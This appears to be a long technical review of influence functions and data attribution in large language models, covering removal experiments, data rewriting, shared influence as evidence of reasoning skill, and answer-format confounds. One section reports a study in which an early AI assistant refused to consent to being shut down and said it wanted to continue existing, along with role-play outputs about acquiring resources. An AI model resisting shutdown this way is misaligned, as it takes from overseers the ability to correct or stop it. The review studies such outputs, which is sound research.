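Influence scores matter only if they correspond to real effects. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reported that influence functions usually performed poorly. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-weight models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small mixed data sets, then checked whether the top-scoring training example for a query was of the expected kind. They tested LiSSA, DataInf (a faster approximation), and the plain dot product. For comparison, they ranked examples by how closely the model's internal activations on each example matched its activations on the query.

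In one task, the fine-tuning data mixed harmful instructions with ordinary ones, and the query was a harmful response. When half the data was harmful, the three gradient-based methods picked a harmful example for Llama 2 at least 92 percent of the time. When 8 percent was harmful, they did so at most 7 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for matching activations. In another task, the models labelled sentences with one of five emotions. The gradient-based methods found an example with the same emotion for 27 to 33 percent of Llama 2's queries, compared with 89 percent for matching activations. All the methods did well on simple arithmetic problems.

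These tests mostly measure whether a method finds examples in the same category as the query, rather than whether those examples influenced the answer. Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples would share the query's category. This assumption favors matching activations, which is designed to find similar examples, and a method that correctly traced an answer to a dissimilar text would have failed. They also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected, and on the emotion and grammar tasks, the examples chosen by matching activations produced better models. That is more direct evidence, but it shows which examples make a good small training set, not what happens when those examples are missing from a large one.

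One of the three causes Li and colleagues proposed is that damping can outweigh the curvature, so a compute-heavy calculation gives nearly the same ranking as a dot product. This happens in the two-direction example if damping rises to 100, and the rare direction's share falls back to 4 percent. Another proposed cause is that it is hard to know whether fine-tuning has converged.

Their third and most fundamental objection is that changes in weights need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples moved its weights about as far as fine-tuning on harmless ones, but its compliance with harmful requests rose to 91 percent after the former and stayed below 1 percent after the latter. This objection is weaker than it looks because an influence score depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. The formula multiplies the movement by the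 query's gradient, so two movements of equal length can have very different effects on the same query.

### Comparing scores with removal

Deng and colleagues tested unrolling methods against actual removal. They removed one example from the only update that used it, replayed the rest of training with everything else the same, and measured the change in loss on held-out examples. They then compared the order of the measured and predicted changes using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

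The largest correctable error came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW, called AdamW-influence, which raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

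The remaining error came mainly from the straight-line approximation, and it grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the removal. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested and 0.28 at the highest. In small image classifiers, predictions for examples from the last few steps were almost perfect at every learning rate. The growth in error over training steps is discouraging for pretraining, which takes far more steps than any of these experiments. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error for each example that doesn't require retraining. In the image classifiers, its correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could at least flag less reliable scores.

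MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, computes the derivative exactly, apart from rounding error, by replaying the training run and differentiating the query's loss back through every step. Because the derivative is a rate of change, it can still miss part of the effect of removing a whole example.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared MAGIC with other methods on three pretrained models. They trained each model further on 512 short Wikipedia passages, in 16 steps. For each of 50 randomly chosen passages, they then replayed the training without that passage and measured the change in loss on 64 held-out passages. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, with each method limited to one high-end processor.

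| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradient entries | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| MAGIC | 0.83 | out of memory | out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.77 | 0.28 | out of disk space |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

MAGIC took about 21 minutes to score the 64 queries on GPT-2, while EK-FAC took 17 seconds. Three of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed AdamW-influence, so AdamW-influence's narrow lead over MAGIC needs independent confirmation. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to EK-FAC, which approximates how a finished model would respond, not what replaying the training run would produce. Still, the results are a reason for caution about large-model studies that rely on EK-FAC, because in this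 setting its scores partly predicted the effect of removing passages but often ranked individual passages in the wrong order.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Changing a model's behaviour usually requires altering many training examples at once. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that this often has little effect. They used a range of attribution methods to find the fine-tuning data behind traits of OLMo models, such as heavy use of bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. Filtering out that data and retraining barely changed most of the traits.

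In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues partly answered such negative results in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They argued that a failed deletion experiment doesn't show whether the scores picked the wrong examples or deletion is a weak way to use the right ones. To separate these possibilities, they applied different changes to the same examples.

Their main test was about abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data of four open models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, using 300 such questions as the query. They then took the highest-scoring 2.5 percent of the data and the lowest-scoring 2.5 percent. They deleted each set, doubled its weight, or kept its instructions and rewrote its responses either to abstain or to answer. After each change, they retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same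 order. They repeated the procedure with randomly chosen examples.

Deletion and upweighting had weak, unstable effects, sometimes the opposite of the intended effect, and changing the size of the weighting produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting worked much better. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model abstained on 47 percent of the unanswerable questions before any changes. Rewriting random examples to abstain raised this to 50 percent, and rewriting the examples with the highest or lowest scores raised it to 60 or 63 percent. Rewriting also caused some unnecessary abstention.

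A second test measured how often the same model refused harmful requests, and results are available for all the changes. The original model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, where higher is safer. In this table, "top-scoring" examples are those scored as most favourable to refusal.

| Change | Top-scoring examples | Lowest-scoring examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
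| Deleted | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Given double weight | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Deleting the top-scoring examples did no more damage than deleting random ones, and doubling the weight of the top-scoring examples slightly lowered safety when it should have raised it. Rewriting them to comply did far more damage than rewriting random examples. But on a separate set of harmful jailbreak prompts, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much, to 0.35, compared with 0.33 for the top-scoring ones.

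Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting doesn't test the influence formula, because a new response has a new gradient. Their result supports a more modest use of the scores, to find examples where a different response would change the model's behaviour. In the smallest model, EK-FAC scores did this better over the course of training than TRAK, plain dot products or matching the model's internal representations, so the curvature correction seems to help. But the scores are meant to predict the effects of deleting or upweighting examples, and for those changes the experiment strengthens the case against the scores.

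The better results from removing single passages may be consistent with this. Those experiments measured how very small changes in loss ranked, whereas Luo and colleagues looked for a visible change in behaviour after altering a whole group. Scores could rank individual examples reasonably well even if thousands of other examples teach the same behaviour and compensate when any group is removed. So when deleting the top-scoring examples changes nothing, the scores may be wrong or the behaviour may have many other sources.

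## Inferring skill from influence shared across questions

Even when deleting a few documents changes nothing, the documents that score highest for a question may still reveal how the model answers it. Two large studies use them this way to argue that a model has a general skill. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a model retrieves a stored answer, the top-scoring documents should include some that contain the answer or the steps that lead to it. Questions with different answers should depend on different documents.
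2. If a model applies a procedure, documents that explain or demonstrate the procedure should help with every question that needs it, whatever numbers the question contains.
3. For some kinds of question, the same documents help with many different questions, and the top-scoring documents don't contain the answers.
4. Therefore the model answers those questions by applying a procedure, not by retrieving answers.

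The argument needs both observations in the third step. Shared influence alone might only mean that the questions have similar wording, and the answers might seem to be missing only because the researchers never searched the documents that contain them. The argument also assumes that influence scores reflect real dependence, which the removal experiments only partly support.

### More abstract matches in larger models

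The approach comes from Grosse and colleagues, who studied four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Their queries included simple sentence completions, coding tasks, word problems and role-playing.

Grosse and colleagues first looked at whether an output depends on a few training sequences or on many, and found something in between. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences supplied between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But even the top scores were small. In plots of eight queries on the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A sequence with a score of 1 would make the completion about 2.7 times as likely, which is far too little to explain how a model produces several specific sentences. They concluded that typical outputs don't come from memorizing a handful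 of sequences. A model could still have memorized a text that occurs in many copies, since each copy would then add little influence.

The content of the top sequences changed with model size. In one query, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the assistant works out the total. For the smallest model, a top sequence came from a legal dispute about the clips that hold up an elevator car. For the largest, the top two were a worked trigonometry problem and a passage explaining a statistical paradox by counting friendships in a small group. In another query, the task was to complete a binary search program with meaningless variable names. The largest model's top sequences included a binary search in a different programming language, with ordinary variable names.

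Influence across languages was also stronger in larger models. Grosse and colleagues translated two queries into Korean and Turkish, then measured how strongly the English sequences most influential for the originals influenced the translations. In the smallest model, those sequences had almost no influence on the translations. In the largest, they influenced the translations of one query as strongly as they influenced the English original, according to Grosse's 2023 talk about the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*.

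Simple facts followed a different pattern. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the 100 most influential sequences often contained the needed information in models of every size. Influence also tended to be concentrated in the upper layers, near the output, for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation. Both contrasts fit the argument, but they come from a selection of queries, not from a test designed to separate skill from stored content.

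### Famous passages and reversed phrases

According to the first step of the argument, retrieval should be detectable from the most influential training sequences. Grosse and colleagues tested this with six queries built from famous passages that the assistant could complete, including the Gettysburg Address. For every query, the top-scoring sequences contained the exact passage, and the top 100 were all nearly identical to it.

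The scores varied widely. The top sequence for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the top sequence for the opening of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, less than the 0.081 that the passage about friendships scored for Natalia's clips. A low score per document therefore doesn't indicate skill, and in these cases only reading the documents reveals the memorization. The six passages are also easy cases, because so many web pages repeat them word for word. Grosse and colleagues accept that their models may have memorized other material in subtler ways that the method missed.

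They also found that influence depends heavily on word order. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the top sequences consistently mentioned the office before the name. To find out why, they invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff and scored made-up training sentences that stated it in various ways. Rewording the sentence barely changed its influence as long as the name came last, but putting the name first cut the influence sharply. Deleting everything except the name from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

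Order also mattered for translation. A text with English lines followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. With each pair reversed, it scored 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model represents words it has already read in its lower layers and forms predictions in its upper layers, so learning about a name in one of these roles doesn't carry over to the other.

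In his talk, Grosse describes later training experiments by other researchers that confirmed the effect. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts stated in one order, and its predictions were no better than chance when they tested it on the reverse order. This is now called the reversal curse. Influence scores had pointed to the limitation before anyone trained a model to check, which is a useful success for the method. The result also complicates the idea of range of use. The fact about Zorald Pfaff survives rewording, so the model would store more than a string of words, yet it could use the fact in only one direction. The translation result suggests that a skill can have the same restriction.

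### The assistant that refused to be shut down

The best-known query in the work by Grosse and colleagues came from a conversation with an early version of Anthropic's AI assistant. The user said that the experiment was over and the assistant had to be shut down, but that it first had to consent. The assistant called this unfortunate news and refused. It wrote that it enjoyed living and learning and wanted to continue for as long as possible, and that it did not want to be shut down even though it understood its existence depended on the experiment.

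For the smallest model, all of the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One described the shortage of Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. Another was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing".

For the largest model, the top sequence was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. Minutes before the spaceship's engines fire, the computer Hal says it is sorry that the crew can't stay and asks why, while a crew member suspects that Hal is lonely. The second sequence, which doesn't involve AI, describes a man dying of thirst in the desert, too weak to crawl away from a snake. Grosse and colleagues also searched a smaller set of sequences chosen for sharing distinctive words with the query. The top result in that set was a conversation between the brain,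 stomach and other body parts of a person with chronic illnesses.

They found no near-copies of the assistant's sentences, and concluded that the model was imitating at a high level of abstraction, having learned from stories and descriptions how certain characters behave when their existence is threatened. Two other role-playing queries supported this interpretation. In one, the assistant stated that its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources, and in the other it planned paperclip production as a superintelligent agent might. The largest model's top sequences for both were almost entirely articles about the dangers of powerful AI.

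The rival explanation is that the model represents an agent with goals and works out what that agent should do to achieve them. If so, Grosse and colleagues would have expected some of the most influential sequences to be about complex plans, but they saw none. They call this only weak evidence against planning, because the model could have learned to plan from so many examples that no single one ranked among the most influential. They prefer imitation because it is simpler and fits the results.

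The same difficulty affects the argument for skill. Documents that teach a narrow procedure, such as finding a slope, may rank near the top. But if thousands of kinds of text contribute to a broader ability, the top-ranked documents may include none that appear to teach it. The method is therefore likely to miss the most general skills.

A remark in Grosse's talk supports the imitation reading more directly. The assistant didn't give that sort of response when the question was about staplers instead of paperclips. An agent that could plan for any goal should be able to plan for staplers as well as paperclips. Imitation would explain the difference, because the paperclip-maximizing AI is a standard thought experiment in writing about AI risk and appears by name in many of the top sequences. This is a single comparison, but it doesn't depend on the influence scores being right, because it comes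 from changing the question.

Another limit of this reading is that the scores came from pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant. The scores can help explain how the refusal became a possible response before fine-tuning, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it. The theme of survival is also an interpretation. For seven queries, crowdworkers judged most of the top sequences relevant, but they saw each sequence beside its query, and people looking for a connection between two texts can often find one.

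### Eighty questions and five million documents

Ruis and colleagues tested the argument quantitatively, using mathematics questions and a comparison group of factual questions. In a blog post about the work, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) explain that they began the project expecting the opposite, that models would retrieve the answers to simple reasoning steps.

Ruis and colleagues studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights and the same pretraining data. They sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from that data, about 2.5 billion tokens in all. They scored every document for 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions per model, plus 20 control questions.

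Half the reasoning questions for each model required finding the slope of a line. The rest were two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model, and linear equations for the larger one. Ruis and colleagues chose tasks on which the model got at least 80 percent of a larger set of questions right, and they chose the factual questions so that each model answered half of them correctly. Because longer answers accumulate larger scores, they divided each score by the amount of information in the answer.

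For each question, they then searched the top 500 documents for the answer, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the matches by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents.

| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7-billion-weight model | 35-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
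| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

The facts the models had stored were evidently not tied to one wording, since some of the factual answers appeared in documents in other languages. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, one influential document was a Portuguese news story about a young climber that gave the height of Everest in metres.

For slopes, the top documents often contained a method instead. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the slope in order to write the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula. In the larger model, documents with such methods appeared 51 times among the top 100 for the 20 slope questions, but only eight of them were distinct. In the smaller model, 18 distinct documents made up 38 appearances. This is the clearest case of the same documents helping with many questions.

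To measure shared influence across the whole sample, Ruis and colleagues correlated the 5 million scores for one question with those for another. The correlation between factual questions averaged 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. Between slope questions in the smaller model it averaged 0.32, and for some pairs of reasoning questions it reached 0.96.

### What the control questions rule out

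Slope questions resemble one another more than factual questions do, so documents could influence them similarly without teaching the model to find a slope. The control questions test this possibility. One reads, "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" It shares the topic and much of the wording of the real slope questions, but the answer only needs to be copied. In the smaller model, its influence scores had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for the real slope questions.

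Ruis and colleagues also used questions from outside each task to set a threshold. For each reasoning task, the threshold was the highest correlation between any of its questions and a question that required no reasoning. They then counted how many pairs of questions within the task exceeded it. For factual questions, they made the same comparison against the other groups of questions.

| Questions | Model | Pairs above the bar |
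|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
| Factual | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
| Factual | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

The threshold is strict because a single unusual pair can raise it. Correlations for slope questions still exceed it easily, but those for linear equations mostly don't. Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial features mainly explain the correlations for linear equations, and note that the larger model was also less reliable at that task. Their evidence for a shared procedure therefore covers three of the four combinations of task and model.

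The controls don't rule out every superficial cause. The answer to the control question repeats a number, while the answers to the real questions set out a calculation line by line. Documents laid out as worked solutions might make that layout more likely, whatever the calculation. Answer format clearly has some effect, and it is a large enough confound to need its own experiments. Two slope answers with different numbers but the same layout had a correlation of 0.89, while two with the same result, −22, but different layouts had only 0.55.

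The controls also don't support everything that Ruis and colleagues report about code. They found that code and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming posts, made up a far larger share of the top documents for reasoning questions than of the training data. But these sources were also over-represented among the top documents for the reasoning controls, and among the documents that most lowered the probability of the models' answers. Code's frequency at the top of the rankings is therefore weak evidence that it matters for reasoning.

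### Whether there were answers to find

An answer missing from the top 500 documents is evidence against retrieval only if the sample contained that answer. Ruis and colleagues checked this by searching a random part of the 5 million documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500, and for one question they found a full answer. For slopes and linear equations together, they found answers to only three steps.

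No single task provides strong evidence for both halves of the argument. The arithmetic answers were often in the sample and still had little influence, but only 44 percent of the arithmetic pairs met the threshold for shared influence. The slope questions shared influence most clearly, but their answers seem to have been largely absent from the sample, so unsurprisingly none reached the top of the rankings.

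The larger model must have stored the facts it got right, yet for 70 percent of all its factual questions the top 500 documents didn't contain the answer. A missing answer to any one question is therefore weak evidence that the model hadn't stored it. Forty misses in a row are much stronger evidence, because if each reasoning question had the same 30 percent chance as a factual one of having its answer in the top documents, forty independent misses would have a probability below one in a million. But that comparison assumes that the sample contained both kinds of answer equally often, which probably isn't true for slopes and equations.

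Ruis and colleagues themselves raise the most serious version of this problem, which is that the models may retrieve their reasoning from documents so rare that the sample missed them. Suppose the sample held one training document in a thousand, and five documents in the full data worked out the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47). The sample would then have a 99.5 percent chance of missing all five. The researchers would see only documents with weak influence, which might well be general lessons on slopes.

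They give three reasons for thinking this unlikely:

- The top documents are plainly relevant to the questions, and many answers to reasoning steps are in the sample without having much influence.
- The correlations within a task are highly significant.
- Control questions that look similar mostly don't show these correlations.

They add that a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

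The first reply works for arithmetic but not for slopes, given how few steps they found. The second adds little, because with 5 million documents even a correlation of about 0.0025 would be as statistically significant as the ones they report, if the documents count as independent. The size of the slope correlations and their absence from the controls are better evidence. But a model could learn a general method from common documents and also recall particular results from rare ones, and a sample would reveal only the influence of the common ones. In his talk, Grosse proposed searching the entire training set for this reason. If a model solves a programming problem and the training set contains nothing similar, the model has probably done more than recall a solution.

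A model could also retrieve answers from very common documents. It may have memorized 3 × 7 = 21 from multiplication tables, which are so common that each page would have a low score, though not obviously lower than the scores of unrelated pages. Having many copies also didn't keep the famous passages from reaching the top of their rankings.

### Concentration, omitted layers and fine-tuning

Ruis and colleagues expected models to rely heavily on a few specific documents when retrieving facts and to draw a little from many when reasoning. The results partly supported this. For the same amount of information in the answer, documents usually had less total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, and that influence varied less from question to question.

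But in the larger model, influence was more concentrated at the top of the ranking for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues fitted a curve to the top 500 scores for each question. For questions the larger model answered correctly, scores fell with rank r roughly as r^(−0.36) for reasoning and r^(−0.32) for facts. On those curves, the 500th document has about 11 percent of the top document's influence for reasoning and 14 percent for facts.

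The difference is small, and they suggest it may be noise. For the slope question with the steepest curve, the top document was a page about lunar eclipses. They also suggest that a model may memorize a fact only after training on it many times, in which case retrieving the fact would also depend on many documents. If so, the spread of influence can't distinguish skill from stored content, and the argument has to rest on what the documents contain and which questions share them.

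A comparison between the two models is harder to interpret. They had the same pretraining data and received 36 identical prompts, but their scores for the same prompt had an average correlation of only 0.02, or 0.03 for slopes alone. Ruis and colleagues infer that the larger model learns from very different documents than the smaller one, in line with the more abstract matches in the earlier study. Noise in the scores would produce the same result. However, lessons on slopes ranked in the top 100 for both models, so the scores may be more trustworthy at the very top than across the whole sample.

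Like the earlier study, this one scored only the multilayer perceptron layers and treated attention as fixed. That omission may matter most for the numbers in an answer, which are the part that would settle the question. Ruis and colleagues noticed that the particular numbers hardly affected the correlations, and they suggest that attention may determine those numbers. If so, the scores explain why the model writes out the steps of a slope calculation, but not how it gets −1.

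Ruis and colleagues also left out fine-tuning data: they generated the answers with fine-tuned models but scored only pretraining documents. They reply that, according to earlier research, fine-tuning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that pretraining supplied the method, but it is less convincing for the layout of the answers, which accounts for part of the correlation and which fine-tuning may well have shaped.

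The retraining tests used only fine-tuning data. Removing the documents with the highest influence before retraining a 7-billion-parameter model reduced its accuracy more than removing random documents or ones chosen by gradient similarity. Nobody has pretrained either Command R model again without the documents that teach slopes.

Ruis and colleagues conclude only that models appear able, in principle, to reason by combining procedures from many documents, and that models may still retrieve answers that occur often enough in the training data. The skill they describe is also narrow. Scores for slope questions did not correlate with scores for linear equations, so they found no sign that learning one kind of problem helped with the other.

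### Later tests of the argument

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) objects that earlier studies of pretraining data, including Ruis and colleagues' study, never verified that high-scoring documents have the property that matters. A document could score highly because of another feature that often accompanies that property.

They tested this by choosing a property of some training examples, such as a grammatical rule or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They trained one model on all the data and another without the examples that had the property, and checked whether only the first had learned it. Then they checked whether influence scores picked out the removed examples. The models were GPT-2 style and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. On average the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always have the property, and how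 often they did varied with the property, the model's size and the scoring method.

This partly supports using top documents as evidence, but the design suits stored content better than skill because it requires a property that particular examples carry. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that no set of examples fully isolates an ability that a model builds by combining different texts. An example would be a model that learns slopes from algebra, code and geometry together.

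*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studied the fine-tuning data that Ruis and colleagues had left out. The researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics and programming problems with worked solutions, then scored each example by its influence on the average log-probability of 100 correct answers. Examples from the same subject as the questions had the most influence, but programming examples also helped with mathematics and vice versa. Hard mathematics problems helped with both subjects, while easy programming problems helped most with programming.

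These results suggest a broader skill than the one Ruis and colleagues found. But an average over 100 answers doesn't show whether an example helps with all of them or strongly with a few, and the argument from shared influence depends on which it is. The most influential words in mathematics were often connecting words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", while in programming they were mostly headings and syntax. Some of what the model learned from the examples may therefore have been a style of writing out solutions.

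Kou and colleagues then used the scores to change the data, replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones. They kept the total at 17,000 and fine-tuned again. They also tried the reverse. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two years of AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition, and on a programming benchmark.

| Model and fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
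|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 33.8 |
| 7 billion, as the scores suggest | 20.0 | 16.7 | 35.3 |
| 7 billion, the reverse | 13.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 14 billion, original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 45.3 |
| 14 billion, as the scores suggest | 23.0 | 23.3 | 45.5 |
| 14 billion, the reverse | 20.0 | 23.3 | 43.8 |

The smaller model's score on AIME 2024 doubled, but each AIME year has only 30 problems, and the model solved just three more. The reverse change also raised three of the four AIME results. Both changes introduced new problems, which may account for some of the gain. The programming results follow the predicted order in both models, though the improvements over the original data are small.

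*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compares procedures with facts without using influence scores. In one experiment, models answered questions with written help, which was either facts, such as definitions and theorems, or procedures, such as solution plans and ways to check a result. Both helped, and procedures generally helped more. This shows what models can use when they read it while answering, which may differ from what they learned in training.

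Training experiments give more direct evidence that a model can acquire a skill from text without the answers. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes small models that first trained on the output of simple rules, such as sequences of nested brackets, and then learned other tasks. Different rules improved different abilities. Nested brackets helped models find an item in a long input, but several other kinds of rule-generated data did not. Some rule-generated data prepared models for multiplication better than ordinary web text did.

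In *Procedural Pretraining*, training on balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10 to 98 percent on a task that requires recalling an item from a long input. Strings of brackets contain no facts or worked answers that a model could repeat later, so whatever the model carried over from them was a skill. The researchers know the source of that skill because they chose the data.

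## Whether scores track the task, the wording or the answer format

Suppose a model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the slope of a line. A worked slope problem in the training data could make that answer more probable by teaching the calculation. A geography quiz could do the same by teaching the model to reply with a single capital letter. An article about ski slopes shares a word with the question, and an essay on the history of geometry shares its topic. Any of these texts could have a gradient similar to the query's, and a single influence score doesn't show which kind of similarity produced it.

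In ordinary data, a given task tends to come with particular wording and a particular answer format. Tests of factual knowledge are often multiple choice, for example, so a method that detects knowledge and one that detects multiple-choice answers would pick many of the same examples. Even the control questions that Ruis and colleagues used changed both the calculation and the layout of the answer. To separate the effects of task, wording and format, an experiment has to put the same problems into several answer formats and different problems into the same format.

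### The same questions in seven answer formats

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, ran this experiment. They took questions from five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of computer code. They then rewrote each benchmark in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

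- a two-way judgment, answered True/False or Yes/No
- a choice among four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4
- a short piece of structured text in JSON, a standard data format

This produced 35 data sets. They took 64 examples from each and computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. They left out the embedding and unembedding weights so that two data sets wouldn't look similar just because both used the word "True".

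They compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling each gradient to length 1. Gradients of single examples are noisy, and the noise pulls the average similarity between two data sets towards zero. To correct for this, they divided by the similarity within each data set:

corrected similarity = (average cosine between A and B) / √(average cosine within A × average cosine within B)

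If the average cosine were 0.10 between two data sets and 0.25 within each, for instance, the corrected similarity would be 0.40.

That is close to the result for data sets with different tasks and the same answer format. When the same questions appeared in different classes of format, the corrected similarity was close to zero. The 280 pairs of data sets that shared neither a task nor a class of format averaged −0.001, so having the same questions made no detectable difference once the class of format changed.

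The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion weights. It also held at ten pretraining checkpoints of an OLMo model, ten checkpoints of Pythia, and each stage of OLMo's later fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues conclude that answer format, not task content, determines gradient similarity.

The design supports this conclusion well for short answers, but none of the seven formats includes written working. When the whole answer is "B", the loss covers little besides the choice of a letter, so few tokens depend on the calculation, whereas a worked slope solution has many tokens that depend on the method. Kim and colleagues treat the influence of pretraining documents on longer generated text as a separate matter, so their result doesn't overturn the evidence for shared procedures. It does make the effect of answer layout in that evidence harder to dismiss.

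The similarity scores may also estimate influence correctly. Training on one quiz can improve a model's answers to another in the same format, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in a matching format often raises benchmark results. However, this influence is not evidence of a shared skill.

They also looked for the effect in practice, using LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning data by gradient similarity to a target task. Its developers have published the examples it selected for three targets, each time the top 5 percent of a pool of about 270,000. Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for a multiple-choice target as in the pool. Step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common in the selection for a target with step-by-step answers, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for a target with short answers.

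Letter answers make up only 0.9 percent of the pool, so even at 3.7 times that share they are only about 3 percent of the selection. The published selections also come from ordinary data, where format and task may still occur together, so they are consistent with the controlled experiment but wouldn't establish its conclusion alone.

### Rewording the query

A second way to test for surface effects is to keep the content of the query and change how it is written. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of the target examples for each of five benchmarks, varying the wording or formatting slightly. For each version, they selected the top 5 percent of a training pool. They then measured the overlap between selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either.

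With LESS, the top-ranked examples for different versions of a task overlapped by an average of 48 percent on Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and 40 percent on Qwen3 (4 billion). Random selections would overlap by about 3 percent, so the scores clearly depended on something the versions had in common. But for school mathematics problems on Qwen3, the overlap fell to 13 percent, meaning the top-ranked examples for one version were mostly different from those for another.

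Gu and colleagues found that gradients from a single layer near the middle of the model were more stable. Using only that layer raised the average overlap to 56 percent for Llama 2 and 47 percent for Qwen3. The choice of layer therefore explains some, but not most, of the sensitivity to wording.

### Whether curvature weighting removes the effect

Kim and colleagues measured plain gradient cosines, and LESS adjusts gradients only with the optimizer's running averages. Neither applies the full curvature correction of EK-FAC, which the studies of shared influence used. That correction could in principle weaken or strengthen the effect of format. It would shrink the contribution of an answer format that is common in the training data. But questions followed by a single letter are rare in web text, so a correction estimated from web text might enlarge that format's contribution.

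In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used queries that stated facts in fixed templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". Even after a curvature correction estimated from the training data, many of the top-ranked texts largely matched the template's wording. They therefore mixed in a second curvature estimate, computed from the queries themselves, to reduce the influence of whatever the queries had in common. In a search through 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the share of facts with a supporting sentence among the top ten results rose from 41 to 50 percent.

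*DATE-LM* tested EK-FAC, among other methods, by hiding fewer than 100 harmful examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and ranking all the training data by its influence on other harmful examples. The test was then repeated with about a hundred refusals of harmful requests added to the data. On a scale where 1 means every harmful example ranks above everything else, EK-FAC's average fell from 0.61 to 0.33 for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. A plain dot product fell from 0.55 to 0.30, so EK-FAC's curvature correction gave almost no protection.

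*DATE-LM* attributes the drop to similar style. The refusals also share a topic with the harmful requests, so this test can't separate style from topic. Repeating the format experiment with EK-FAC scores would show more directly whether curvature weighting removes the effect of format. Until someone does, it is reasonable to expect that the weighting changes the effect but doesn't reliably remove it.

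### Tracing a fact to the sentences that state it

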